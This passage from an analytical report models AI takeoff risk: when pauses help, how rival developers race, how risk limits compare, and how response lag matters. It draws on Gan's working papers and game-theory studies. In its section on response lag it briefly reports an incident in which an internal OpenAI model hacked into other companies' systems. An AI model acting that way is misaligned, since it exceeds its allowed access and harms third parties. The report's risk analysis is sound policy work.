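People also learn during the wait. At the usual safety share they add σ to safety knowledge in a month, which removes a fraction of about σ from every later hazard. If A is the hazard still ahead, meaning all the H that the rest of the takeoff would add, a month's learning saves about σ × A. The value of a month is therefore

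σA − w

and the pause lowers risk if

σA > w

If safety research gets more or less than its usual share during the pause, σ × y(s) replaces σ.

In this test, step hazard counts toward the hazard ahead, which research can reduce, but not toward the risk added by waiting. The case for pausing is therefore stronger in a world with more step hazard and less state hazard, even though slowing down doesn't reduce step hazard by itself.

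The test also works for long pauses. Each month of learning lowers the hazard of waiting and the hazard ahead by the same fraction, so if the first month is worth taking, the twelfth is too, though it helps less because less danger remains. An endless pause at the Automated Coder would bring total H down towards 0.027, according to arithmetic with Gan's inputs, so a developer would never have a safety reason to resume.

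That result is hard to believe, because it follows from the assumption that researchers never run out of useful things to learn from the first system. The fitted yield removes 64 percent of later hazard in a year, and in the model this continues year after year. In Bostrom's phases, a rate like that lasts only about four months before progress slows. The model is better suited to comparing pauses of a year or so than to finding the ideal length.

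### Twelve months at the start

Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the Automated Coder, keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety research, and then follows the full-speed path. At that point the entire hazard of 1.386 is still ahead.

1. Twelve months of research at 0.086 a month adds 1.033 to safety knowledge.
2. This multiplies later hazard by e^(−1.033), or 0.356, so H falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
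3. The first system's state hazard is 0.00235 a month and falls as people learn. Over the pause this adds 0.018.
4. Total H is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40 percent.

The pause therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The research removes about 50 times as much hazard as the waiting adds.

Gan chose the yield to produce this result, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work this well. He started from the 40 percent and worked backwards to the yield, σ, which gave 0.086116. If he had assigned the same 40 percent to a 24-month pause, the yield would have been about 0.045.

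The AI Futures Project originally gave the 40 percent figure for a risk limit, not a pause. Gan says that applying it to a 12-month pause with constant compute is a modelling assumption.

He also simulates a risk limit in the finished model, and it does much worse, with a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 40 percent. The limit is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 0.0492 in total, and it makes the takeoff a year longer. The risk is higher because full-speed development would exceed the limit from about month 13, and the rule then keeps the hazard rate near 0.0492 until month 30. Those 17 months add about 0.83 to H.

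So the model doesn't reproduce the judgment its yield is based on when it simulates a risk limit, the rule that judgment was about. Different assessors might run a better risk limit than this one, which only slows developers enough to stay under the cap. But if Gan had fitted the yield to his simulated risk limit, he would probably have needed a higher yield, since the same kind of rule leaves a risk of about 15 percent when the yield is 1.5 times as large.

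The result also depends on how fast the developer moves after the pause. In reality, compute keeps growing during the pause, so to follow the original path a year late, the developer would have to use only 12.5 percent of its compute for capability research instead of 50. If it goes back to 50 percent, it makes up part of the delay. Gan compares the two cases for a pause in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety, and finds a risk of about 15 percent if the developer then keeps to the original pace and 20 percent if it catches up. (The second pause also starts six weeks later, but this accounts for little of the difference.) Catching up lowered the risk when safety research was assumed to have no effect, but at the fitted yield it raises the risk, because the developer reaches the dangerous levels before people have learned as much.

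### Early and late pauses

As the takeoff continues, the hazard ahead falls and the hazard during a pause rises, both of which make a pause less useful. The table below applies the test to pauses that start at different points in a full-speed takeoff. The figures are calculated from Gan's formulas and inputs, with safety research at its usual share. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe if the developer pauses for 12 months and then continues at its original pace.

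| Pause starts in month | Hazard ahead, A | Saved by a month's learning, σA | Added by a month's wait, w | Value of a month | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 | 77% |
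| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

The value of a month reaches zero at month 15.9, which matches the date Gan gives. A pause lowers risk if it starts before then and raises it if it starts later.

Month 15.9 is a poor time to pause, even though about two thirds of the takeoff's hazard is still ahead. A month of research at that point removes only 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard, and pausing prolongs exposure to an existing system that is about 34 times as dangerous to live with as the first one.

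Delaying a pause adds much more risk near the end of the scenario than at the start. A 12-month pause leaves a 67 percent risk if it starts in month 15 and a 90 percent risk if it starts two months later, while moving the start from month 0 to month 6 raises the risk only from 40 to 43 percent. In this scenario, a government could wait six months after the Automated Coder arrives with little added risk, but if it planned to pause at the last safe moment, it could easily start too late.

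Expressing this as a date makes it look easier to judge than it would be. Month 15.9 corresponds to F = 0.58 on a capability index that nobody knows how to measure, and an official would have to recognise that level while capability was rising faster than ever before. The date would also change if the takeoff had a different length or hazard curve.

How the developer uses the pause changes its value a good deal. Gan compares three cases:

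- If all compute goes to customers, people learn at half the usual rate. A month at the start is worth 0.057, and the break-even comes at month 14.8.
- If safety research keeps its 5 percent, a month at the start is worth 0.117, and the break-even comes at month 15.9.
- If the compute freed from capability research goes to safety, a month at the start is worth 0.255, and the break-even comes at month 16.7.

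Using a pause for safety work makes an early month of it more than four times as valuable, but moves the last useful starting date by only two months, so a pause that starts too late still doesn't help.

A developer can also gain a month by going slightly slower throughout the takeoff. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a month gained this way, starting from full speed, lowers total risk by about 0.083. Learning removes 0.108 and extra exposure adds 0.026. This lowers risk less than a month's pause at the start, because some of the extra time comes when systems are already dangerous, but far more than a month's pause near the end.

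### When later research is better

So far the model has used the same yield throughout the takeoff, but Bostrom and the AI Futures Project expect safety research to become more productive as AI gets stronger.

Early research may also become outdated if lessons from weaker systems don't carry over to stronger ones. Gan models this by making safety knowledge lose value as capability rises, so that what people know at F = 0 might have half its value left by F = 1.

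With either change, a later pause can produce more protection against the strongest systems. But it also leaves the earlier part of the takeoff unprotected and exposes people to a more dangerous system during the pause. The later pause is better only if its extra protection afterwards reduces risk by more than these two drawbacks add.

Gan runs the comparison for a 12-month pause in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety. In every case, the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and the developer resumes its original pace after the pause.

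| Yield at the end | Knowledge kept to the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times the start | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A tripling of research yield doesn't by itself justify waiting. A pause at the start already removes about 89 percent of later hazard, so better research has little left to remove. The yield also rises slowly at first, because capability does. By month 12 the yield is only about 38 percent higher than at the start.

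If half the knowledge also becomes outdated, the early pause gives the last and most dangerous systems much less protection. It then makes sense to wait until month 9.2, which lowers the risk from 30 to 27 percent. The gain is small for nine months of waiting, and a government would get it only if it kept its resolve and recognised the right moment to pause.

The case for waiting is stronger in a longer takeoff. When Gan repeats the exercise with 36 months at full speed, an immediate pause is still best if the yield is constant and knowledge keeps its value. If the yield triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best start moves to month 26.1. A pause starting then cuts risk by 50 points, compared with about 44 for an immediate one. Systems stay fairly weak for a long time early in a slow takeoff, and research done in that period may have little bearing on the last few months.

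A limit on the monthly hazard can also force a later pause. With a tripling yield, fading knowledge and a limit of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard within the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the pause starts earlier, too much of the knowledge fades before the final systems arrive, and if it starts later, the hazard exceeds the limit before the pause begins. Of the dates that satisfy the limit, month 13.5 leaves the least total risk, although starting at month 9.2 would leave less. At the scenario's own limit of 0.0492, no starting date keeps the hazard within the limit.

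### Rules that add a year

The test explains why rules with the same maximum delay can reduce risk by very different amounts. Gan adjusts each rule below so that it delays no capability level by more than a year. The exception is the rule that takes compute only from customers, which causes no delay. The numbers show how many percentage points each rule cuts from the 75 percent risk.

| Rule | Constant yield | Yield triples | State hazard continues after takeoff |
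|---|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums for customers and safety research | 59 | 63 | 64 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 55 | 55 | 56 |
| More safety compute taken from customers, with no delay | 29 | 36 | 33 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Risk limit | 11 | 65 | 52 |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 7 | 19 | 30 |

In the first column, the best rules start early and put much more compute into safety research. The risk limit and the rule about older models add most of their time late and have little effect. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the AI Futures Project's, which puts a well-run risk limit first because it saves time for the most dangerous stage.

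The group would be right if safety research became three times as productive by the end. In that case, shown in the second column, the risk limit goes from one of the worst rules to the best, though it beats the compute minimums only by a small margin. A tripling yield made no difference to the best date for a single 12-month pause. It helps the risk limit because that rule spreads the delay over the later levels and moves compute into safety during the delay, so the extra research happens while the yield is high.

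A government that doesn't know whether the yield rises might therefore prefer compute minimums, which do well in all three columns.

Some of the benefit may not require delay, since the third rule in the table takes compute from customers, leaves capability research alone and still cuts risk by 29 points. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies this option in the same takeoff model. He caps customers' loss of service at 11.5 percent of what they would receive during a full-speed takeoff. Within that limit, taking safety compute only from customers, and taking more of it early, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule he tests that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional point.

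Extra research early in the takeoff, like an early pause, is valuable because it protects everything that follows. The research adds no exposure to offset that benefit, because every system still arrives on its original date.

Delay can still be useful. Slowing research also makes customers wait for better models, so a tight limit on lost service leaves little room for it, but rules that accept a year's delay can reach much lower risks, as the compute minimums do. However, if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, there are ways to get more of it without a slow takeoff, and a fair comparison of takeoff speeds should hold safety compute fixed. Much of the difference between the two kinds of pause in the table comes from what developers do with their chips.

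### What the model leaves out

The only catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. This makes an early pause appear to add almost no risk, because the first Automated Coder is unlikely to escape control. A war or an engineered pandemic could happen during the same 12 months, and research on alignment wouldn't make either much less likely.

The basic version also assumes that the danger ends when top-expert-dominating AI arrives, and the last useful date for a pause depends heavily on this assumption. Near the end of the takeoff, little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, but only because the model excludes any hazard after that AI arrives.

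If a quarter of the full-speed hazard instead comes after completion, the same test moves the break-even from month 15.9 to 16.4. Now suppose that the final system's hazard starts at its level on completion and falls only as people learn more. The hazard after completion then adds up to w ÷ σ, where w is the final system's state hazard. The test gives σ × (w ÷ σ) = w, so a pause just before completion exactly breaks even. Any earlier pause is better, because the system people have during the pause is less dangerous and more hazard lies ahead, so the late pauses that were harmful in the table no longer are.

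This supports the reply that a slow takeoff partly substitutes months with weaker systems for months with stronger ones. It also means that two people could agree on every number during the takeoff and still disagree about a pause in month 17, because they disagree about whether top-expert-dominating AI will solve the problem or cause it.

The developer in the model always obeys the rule, and compute grows at the same rate under every policy. A real developer that had to cut its research share might buy more chips to make up for it. The model includes rival developers only as a deadline that allows a year's delay. Gan also treats the yield as a known number in the calculations above, although nobody has measured it.

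The source is a working paper from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output himself. An independent recalculation from his formulas gives the same break-even date, so that arithmetic is sound. The formulas can't show whether a month of safety research removes 8 percent of later hazard, or whether what researchers learn from one system still protects people from the next.

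## How the number of developers changes the total

The takeoff model in the last section follows a single developer that always obeys the rule. Real developers have rivals, and each rival can raise total risk in two ways. It adds hazard by training and running dangerous systems of its own. It also gives the other developers a reason to hurry, which changes how much hazard each of them adds.

Either effect can occur without the other. A small developer that everyone ignores adds its own hazard without changing how fast the others go. Rumours of a secret project that doesn't exist could make every real developer go faster, even though they add no hazard directly. Most formal models of AI races cover the effect on speed and mostly leave out the extra sources of hazard.

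### A race for a shared prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts N identical developers into the takeoff model. Each has its own chips and systems, devotes the usual 5 percent of its compute to safety research, and chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed throughout the takeoff.

A catastrophe at any developer destroys all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive a lead is. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer that is a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

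Suppose one developer considers taking a month longer. If every developer did so, cumulative hazard, H, would fall by V, the value of a month. But only 1/N of the hazard comes from this developer, so by waiting alone it lowers H by V/N. Waiting also has two costs for the developer:

- Its payoff arrives a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r.
- Its chance of winning the prize falls by κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of everything the developer expects to receive, this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the developers' combined payoff, or Π/(Π + NB).

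The developer is indifferent when the benefit equals the two costs. Multiplying both sides by N gives the delay condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least as high as the right-hand side. With three developers, an r of 0.25 percent and a π of one half, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, so the month must lower H by at least 0.083.

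When a common rule slows all three developers together, none of them falls behind the others, and they jointly count all the hazard they remove. The hurdle is therefore r, or 0.25 percent. A month's delay that lowers H by 0.02 is well worth taking for the three together, although none of them would take it alone.

### What more developers do to speed

Adding a developer raises the hurdle twice over. Each developer is responsible for a smaller share of the total hazard, and has one more rival from which it can win the prize. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Gan calculates the following results, all with safety research at 5 percent of compute:

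| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing, a lead half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
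| Three under a common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The three-developer case is an input because Gan chooses κ so that three developers want to race at the pace of the full-speed scenario from the last section. The other rows follow from that choice. The step from three to four developers looks small only because developers keep 5 percent for safety and so can't go above 95 percent.

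The common rule in the last row suits the developers best. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. It also depends heavily on the assumption that safety research stays productive for almost six years, which is even more doubtful than assuming it does for a one-year pause.

In this table, a fourth developer adds risk only through speed. Gan divides a fixed total hazard among the developers, so at a given research share, five developers together are no more dangerous than two. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of rivalry, but it leaves out the more obvious concern that each extra developer could add hazard of its own.

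Gan also considers a version in which each developer keeps the same hazard, a third of the original total, however many others there are. If a fourth developer joins and nobody changes pace, H rises from 1.386 to 1.85 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 84 percent. The pace might fall slightly, because when many developers compete for one prize, each has a small chance of winning it and a month's head start is worth less. In this version the incentive to race is strongest with three developers and then weakens a little, but he finds that total risk still rises with each added developer from one to five.

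Rivalry also depends on how long the takeoff would last at full speed. If κ stays at 0.075 and a full-speed takeoff lasts 12 months, three developers race, putting the maximum share of compute into capability research. If it lasts 36 months, they put in only 33 percent, and the takeoff lasts 39 months. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed in both cases. The shorter takeoff concentrates that risk in fewer months, so each month of waiting adds more exposure and developers have less reason to slow down. A naturally slow takeoff might therefore weaken the race, at least if the number of developers stays the same.

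### Two causes that multiply

The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent under racing and 6 percent under the unlimited common rule. This gap of 69 percentage points arises because developers compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it causes. Knowing which cause matters more would be useful, since a government might be able to change only one of them.

If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total drop from 75 to 6. If we first make each developer count all of its own hazard, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it from 33 to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the total drop.

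The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. With a month's delay, a single developer loses 0.25 percent to discounting and 2.5 percent to worse odds in the contest, or 2.75 percent in total. The developer counts only a third of the hazard, so the delay must reduce the hazard by three times as much, or 8.3 percent, to be worthwhile. Without the contest, this hurdle is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percent. If developers still compete but count all of the hazard, it is 2.75 percent. Either change alone removes most of the hurdle, so whichever is made first accounts for most of the total drop.

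The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, averaged over the two orders. This share depends on Gan's assumptions, so it doesn't measure how important competition is in the AI industry. The share falls to 44 percent when Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent. Gan also chose κ to explain why developers race at 50 percent, so the contest was bound to be important in the baseline.

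### One developer's restraint against a common rule

A developer worried about catastrophe might slow down alone and hope that others follow. Gan compares what this achieves with the effect of the same limit on all three:

| Share chosen by the restrained developer | Rivals' response (from 50%) | Risk with one restrained | Risk if all use that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
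| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, restraint by one developer reduces the risk by less than a third as much as the common rule does. Most of that reduction comes from the fall in that developer's own hazard. If it almost stopped and its rivals carried on at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowing down accounts for only the last four points of the reduction.

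Rivals might not slow down when one developer shows restraint. If the prize is large compared with the rest of the business, they respond to a little restraint by slowing slightly, but if the prize is small, they speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at the boundary between these two cases, so very slight restraint by one developer doesn't change the others' pace, though greater restraint makes them slow down.

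*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a more hopeful model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds an effect in the same direction in his baseline, but it is small. Both results depend on the firm keeping its promise. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three developers to follow the common rule would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

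Rules that require more safety work but don't limit speed leave the same incentive in place. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. It doesn't mention how fast companies develop AI. Gan estimates that if such an agreement raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute at every developer, racing developers would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

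More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research added 25 percent more knowledge and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the developers would respond by going faster, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. The earlier finding that extra safety compute could cut risk a good deal with no delay doesn't account for this response, because that calculation left out rival developers.

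### If everyone publishes

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the race as much as a common rule. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research then advances everyone's systems. It changes the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, so the developer weighs the two as the whole group would. The hurdle falls to r, and total research effort falls to its level under the common rule.

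Real open-source releases are quite different from this. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and companies can keep their best findings private. Gan also leaves out that foreign rivals could read whatever American companies publish.

The calculation assumes that the number of developers and the danger of the shared frontier stay fixed, but publication might make it easier to become a developer. People who couldn't have discovered the methods might be able to copy them, and some of those people might be careless or malicious. Open publication could then remove the existing developers' incentive to race while adding new hazards.

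### Races without a calendar

Economists and philosophers, using quite different models, have found reasons to worry about extra developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) leaves out time. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity towards each other, e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

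When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut only does harm if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so each team becomes more willing to take the risk.

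More teams can also lower the chance of disaster. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and e is 0.5. If μ is 1, so that cutting corners helps a lot, the formulas show the chance of disaster rising from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five. If μ is 6, so that skill matters much more, the chance falls from about 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

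Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so the losing teams add no hazard of their own. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this finding, because rivals who learn they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners to get ahead. It also finds that, under most assumptions, a race is at least as dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. This fits Gan's result that halving κ cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

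Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

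Their results also suggest that the kind of developer that joins matters. According to UChicago Harris, a publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. When there are few firms, giving each more resources may also reduce risk, because each would have enough to work on safety and capability together.

All of these models assume that people behave differently when they have rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. Participants raced to develop a technology and could do so safely or unsafely, with unsafe development being faster. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. An AI race has only one leader, so a larger field would have more developers who are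 behind. But taking risks in a simplified game is very different from taking them with a company, or with everyone's lives, so the experiment is little help in estimating the size of the effect.

### When rivals might stop without a rule

Developers in Gan's model choose a research share once and never react to each other. If they could watch each other and respond, they might slow down voluntarily.

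Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. Suppose one of them thinks the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to rush, it should rush too. But if it expects the rival to wait, rushing would raise the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, which is probably more risk than winning would justify. Both waiting and both rushing are therefore stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. It also depends on both believing in the danger, since a country that doesn't would rush anyway.

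*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down in this way. At any time, each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed, g. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once the leader goes above it, both face a hazard.

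A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. The result depends on the effective hazard of racing, a single number that summarises how dangerous it would be to race from the threshold onwards:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The extra profit from developing faster together is worth more to them than the danger.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium.
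- Between these values, either outcome can last.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm would earn more if both paced than if both raced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. If the other firm still races, the one that slowed gives up its lead for a short period of safety.

So rivals may restrain themselves if the danger is great enough and they recognise it. Faster progress on safety also makes restraint easier to sustain in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, while in Gan's model it makes developers race harder. The results differ because only the first model includes a completely safe pace. There, better safety research raises the speed at which firms can develop AI without risk, so they give up less by staying within that limit. In Gan's model every pace carries some risk, and better research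 makes hurrying less dangerous. Gan's assumption seems closer to the present situation, since nobody can say which level of capability would be completely safe.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that only further development is dangerous and that a firm that stops can never restart. If two firms each see at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would be willing to stop if the other did. The same argument works for more than two firms, so having more firms doesn't by itself prevent them from stopping.

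But the argument holds only if every firm trusts the others to act rationally. If each of two firms thinks the other is likely enough to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Trust would probably be harder to maintain among more developers. As a hypothetical example, if each developer independently had a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them were willing would be 73 percent with three developers and 48 percent with seven. Firms also find it harder to sustain a safe pace when they can hide their progress from each other.

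### If a slow takeoff brings in more developers

These models mostly describe how the number of developers affects speed. Critics of a slow takeoff argue that speed also affects the number of developers, because a longer takeoff gives more of them time to reach the frontier. None of the models is set up to test that claim. Gan fixes the number in advance, both papers by Fudenberg and Koh start with two firms, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues has no calendar time during which anyone could join. The findings that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list in their abstract concern only how the number of firms affects speed and safety.

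Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many extra developers it would take to cancel the benefit of going slowly. It uses Gan's figures, but it isn't one of his results. With three developers, the 18-month race has an H of 1.386. The 30-month takeoff under a common rule has a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, or an H of 0.635, so each developer contributes about 0.21. Suppose that every newcomer obeys the rule and contributes the same amount:

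| Developers in the 30-month takeoff | H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.06 | 65% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 72% |
| 7 | 1.48 | 77% |

The slower takeoff becomes as dangerous as the three-developer race when it involves between six and seven developers. Three or four newcomers would have to join during the extra year, each with as much compute as one of the original developers and each going through the whole takeoff. That seems like a lot for a single year, although it might be possible if governments started their own projects or the leading developers' methods leaked.

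The slower takeoff cuts each developer's hazard by a factor of about 2.2, so it breaks even with the faster one when it has about 2.2 times as many developers. If five companies are already at the frontier when takeoff begins, the break-even number is about eleven.

A newcomer that ignores the rule and races at the original pace contributes 0.46 to H, more than twice as much as one that complies. Adding one such newcomer to the three restrained developers raises the chance of catastrophe to 67 percent. Adding two raises it to 79 percent, which is higher than in the original race. Whether the rule covers newcomers may therefore matter more than how many there are.

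The result also depends on safety research working as well as Gan assumes. If the research achieves nothing, the 30-month takeoff is worse than the race even if no more developers join.

A naturally slow takeoff also leaves less room for newcomers. When a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months and developers race, the chance of catastrophe is 66 percent with three developers, and a fourth at the same pace would raise it to 76 percent. Since Gan assumes the same danger at full speed for both lengths of takeoff, we can't tell from this which kind of world is safer. But it suggests that without a common rule, one extra developer could cancel the advantage of a slow takeoff.

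Newcomers might add less than a full share of hazard. In the baseline, three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the upper half of the capability scale, so a developer that is halfway up when the takeoff ends may contribute only about a quarter as much as one that finishes. Newcomers may also have to compete for the same chips. If more developers share a fixed supply of compute, each climbs more slowly than in this calculation, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect them to devote less of it to safety.

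The biggest uncertainty is whether hazards from different developers add up. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced system matters, so a developer that stays behind adds no hazard. That would be right if there were some level of capability at which any AI escapes control, whoever builds it. Adding the hazards makes more sense if each developer can make its own mistakes, such as a flawed training run or poor security. If each newcomer added half as much hazard as each of the original three, the break-even would rise to about ten developers.

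## How response lag changes the total

In Gan's takeoff model, a month of safety research lowers the hazard rate in the same month. In practice, research takes longer to reduce the hazard, and AI systems keep getting stronger in the meantime. A slow takeoff leaves more time to respond, but this helps only if the response doesn't slow down as well.

### Noticing, deciding and acting

Response lag has three parts: noticing a danger, deciding what to do about it, and acting on the decision. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 1989 American government assessment of START, a nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation, made a similar distinction between collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

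Developers are best placed to notice a danger first because they hold the records of what their systems did. They can also switch off their own models without asking anyone. But a company may run far more agents than its staff can watch, and a lasting fix may require retraining a model, which takes longer than switching it off.

Governments depend heavily on developers to tell them about incidents. According to the think tank IFP, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models hacked into other companies' systems. Governments are also slow to decide what to do. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, had still not become law more than a year later. IFP wants officials and companies to agree on which response each level of capability or risk should trigger, so that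 they have made most of the decisions before a warning comes.

The choice of rule also affects how soon a regulator notices a breach. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each pacing rule. To enforce a pause with all compute going to customers, the regulator would have to observe whether any compute is training or improving models, and to enforce a risk limit, it would have to observe the hazard, as judged by outside assessors. A forbidden training run leaves traces in a data centre, but assessors could misjudge a hazard for months before anything showed they were wrong.

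Every stage of a response is hardest under an international agreement. Each country has to detect what the other may be hiding, confirm that a breach is real, and respond without wrecking the agreement over a false alarm. The tools for checking how another country uses its chips are immature, and IFP reports that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on them.

### A warning halfway up

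On Gan's full-speed path, capability climbs from 0.5 to 1 in about the last three months of the 18-month takeoff. Suppose the first clear sign of danger comes at 0.5, and people then need one, three or twelve months to put a countermeasure in place. Suppose also that the countermeasure, once working, cuts the remaining hazard by half, a figure invented for this example.

The table compares the original takeoff with one that takes twice as long to reach each capability level. Both carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody responds, and both spread the hazard over the capability scale in the same way. The figures are calculated from Gan's formulas.

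| Response lag | Capability gained during the lag, 18-month takeoff | Risk | Capability gained during the lag, 36-month takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58% | 0 | 58% |
| 1 month | 0.11 | 61% | 0.05 | 59% |
| 3 months | 0.50 | 75% | 0.18 | 63% |
| 12 months | 0.50 | 75% | 0.50 | 75% |

With a three-month lag, the countermeasure arrives just too late in the shorter takeoff and cuts the risk by 12 points in the longer one. The extra length makes little difference to people who can respond within a month, and none to people who need a year. It matters most when the lag is about as long as the time left.

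The ratio of the lag to the takeoff period therefore matters more than the lag's length in months. A six-month lag in the 36-month takeoff allows the same capability gain as a three-month lag in the 18-month one. People could also get the benefit of a longer takeoff by responding faster. Cutting the lag from three months to six weeks in the 18-month takeoff lowers the risk to 63 percent, as doubling the takeoff does, without making people live with dangerous systems for longer.

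The ratio can still mislead, because capability doesn't rise evenly. At the start of the 18-month takeoff, capability rises by only 0.04 of the scale during a three-month lag. It rises by 0.20 if the lag starts in month 12, and by the entire remaining half if the lag starts when capability is halfway up the scale. A government that handled an early warning comfortably might therefore assume it was fast enough, and then fail with the same procedures a year later.

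The lag's length in months also matters. If someone deliberately slows a takeoff, a longer wait adds state hazard. The table leaves out this added hazard because it holds the total danger at 75 percent.

### Dates from 2026

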